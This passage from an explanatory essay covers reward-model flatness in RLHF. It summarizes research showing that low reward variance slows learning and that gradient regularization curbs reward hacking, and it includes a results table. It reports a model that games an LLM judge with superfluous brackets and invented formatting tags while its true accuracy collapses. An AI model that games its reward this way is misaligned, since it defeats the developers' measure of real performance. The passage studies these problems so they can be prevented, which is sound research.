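When researchers who train language models call a landscape flat, they usually mean flat in the network's parameters, not in the outcomes people care about. These two kinds of flatness can differ greatly, because curvature depends on how the network is parameterized and because many changes to the parameters barely affect the network's outputs.

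Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if a reward model gives similar scores to all the responses a language model is likely to produce, the training objective has a small gradient with respect to the network's parameters and learning is slow. This happens even if the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance in reward, so reducing the variance by a factor of a thousand makes this minimum time ten times as long.

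One experiment used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and a separate reward model that stood in for true human preferences. One proxy reward function ranked 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses correctly and had a reward variance of 0.63. Another ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11, and it raised the true reward much more slowly. Across the reward functions tested, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with ranking accuracy.

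As training continued, the true reward leveled off sooner under the less accurate proxies, and sometimes fell. Slow learning can thus protect against errors in the proxy if developers stop training early. Suppose the budgeting app starts at the household's true optimum and climbs the proxy in 20 steps, each half the size of the current slope. It reaches the proxy's peak in the stiff direction but moves only 0.95 units in the flat one, compared with 10 if it ran forever.

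Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead treat flatness as a sign that the reward model is accurate. They argue that reward hacking, which means earning a high score in an unintended way, often happens at sharp peaks of the proxy. If two nearly identical responses get very different scores but their true rewards must be similar, the reward model is wrong about at least one of them. Their method penalizes the squared length of the proxy's gradient with respect to the network's parameters, which steers training towards flatter regions.

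They compared it with a KL penalty on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The first two rows of the table give the percentage of answers that a judge preferred to reference answers, and the last two give accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Task and model size | Before | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests, 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
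| General requests, 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, rule-based reward, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Mathematics, language model as judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

In the last row, the judge gave scores from 1 to 5, so the reward was bounded and could not have heavy tails, but without regularization accuracy still fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In a similar run with a smaller model, the model learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began, so developers could watch for this as a warning sign.

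Ackermann and colleagues also tested a KL penalty whose reference policy is reset to the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, the best policy after i rounds is the same as under a single penalty of strength β/i, so the penalty weakens with each round, which is how the household's budget drifted towards the proxy's peak. But when they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize posts, this method did better than any fixed strength they tried. The model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78% of the time, compared with 62% for an ordinary KL penalty. They attribute this to the long training between resets, during which the model settled into flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate. The result depends on the reward model remaining accurate as the policy moves, so it doesn't establish that a moving reference is safe in general.

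The theory behind the gradient penalty assumes that actions are normally distributed and that the true reward changes gradually between similar actions. Ackermann and colleagues note that neither assumption fits language well. For example, changing one digit can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. They also warn that their method could favor a flat but wrong maximum of the proxy reward, although they didn't observe this.

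The household's proxy has such a maximum. The gradient is zero there, and so is a penalty on the gradient, so the penalty doesn't move the maximum and the household loses as much as before. A gradient penalty can steer an optimizer away from sharp peaks that exist only because of errors in the proxy, but it can't correct a small, constant error in the proxy's slope along a direction in which welfare is flat.
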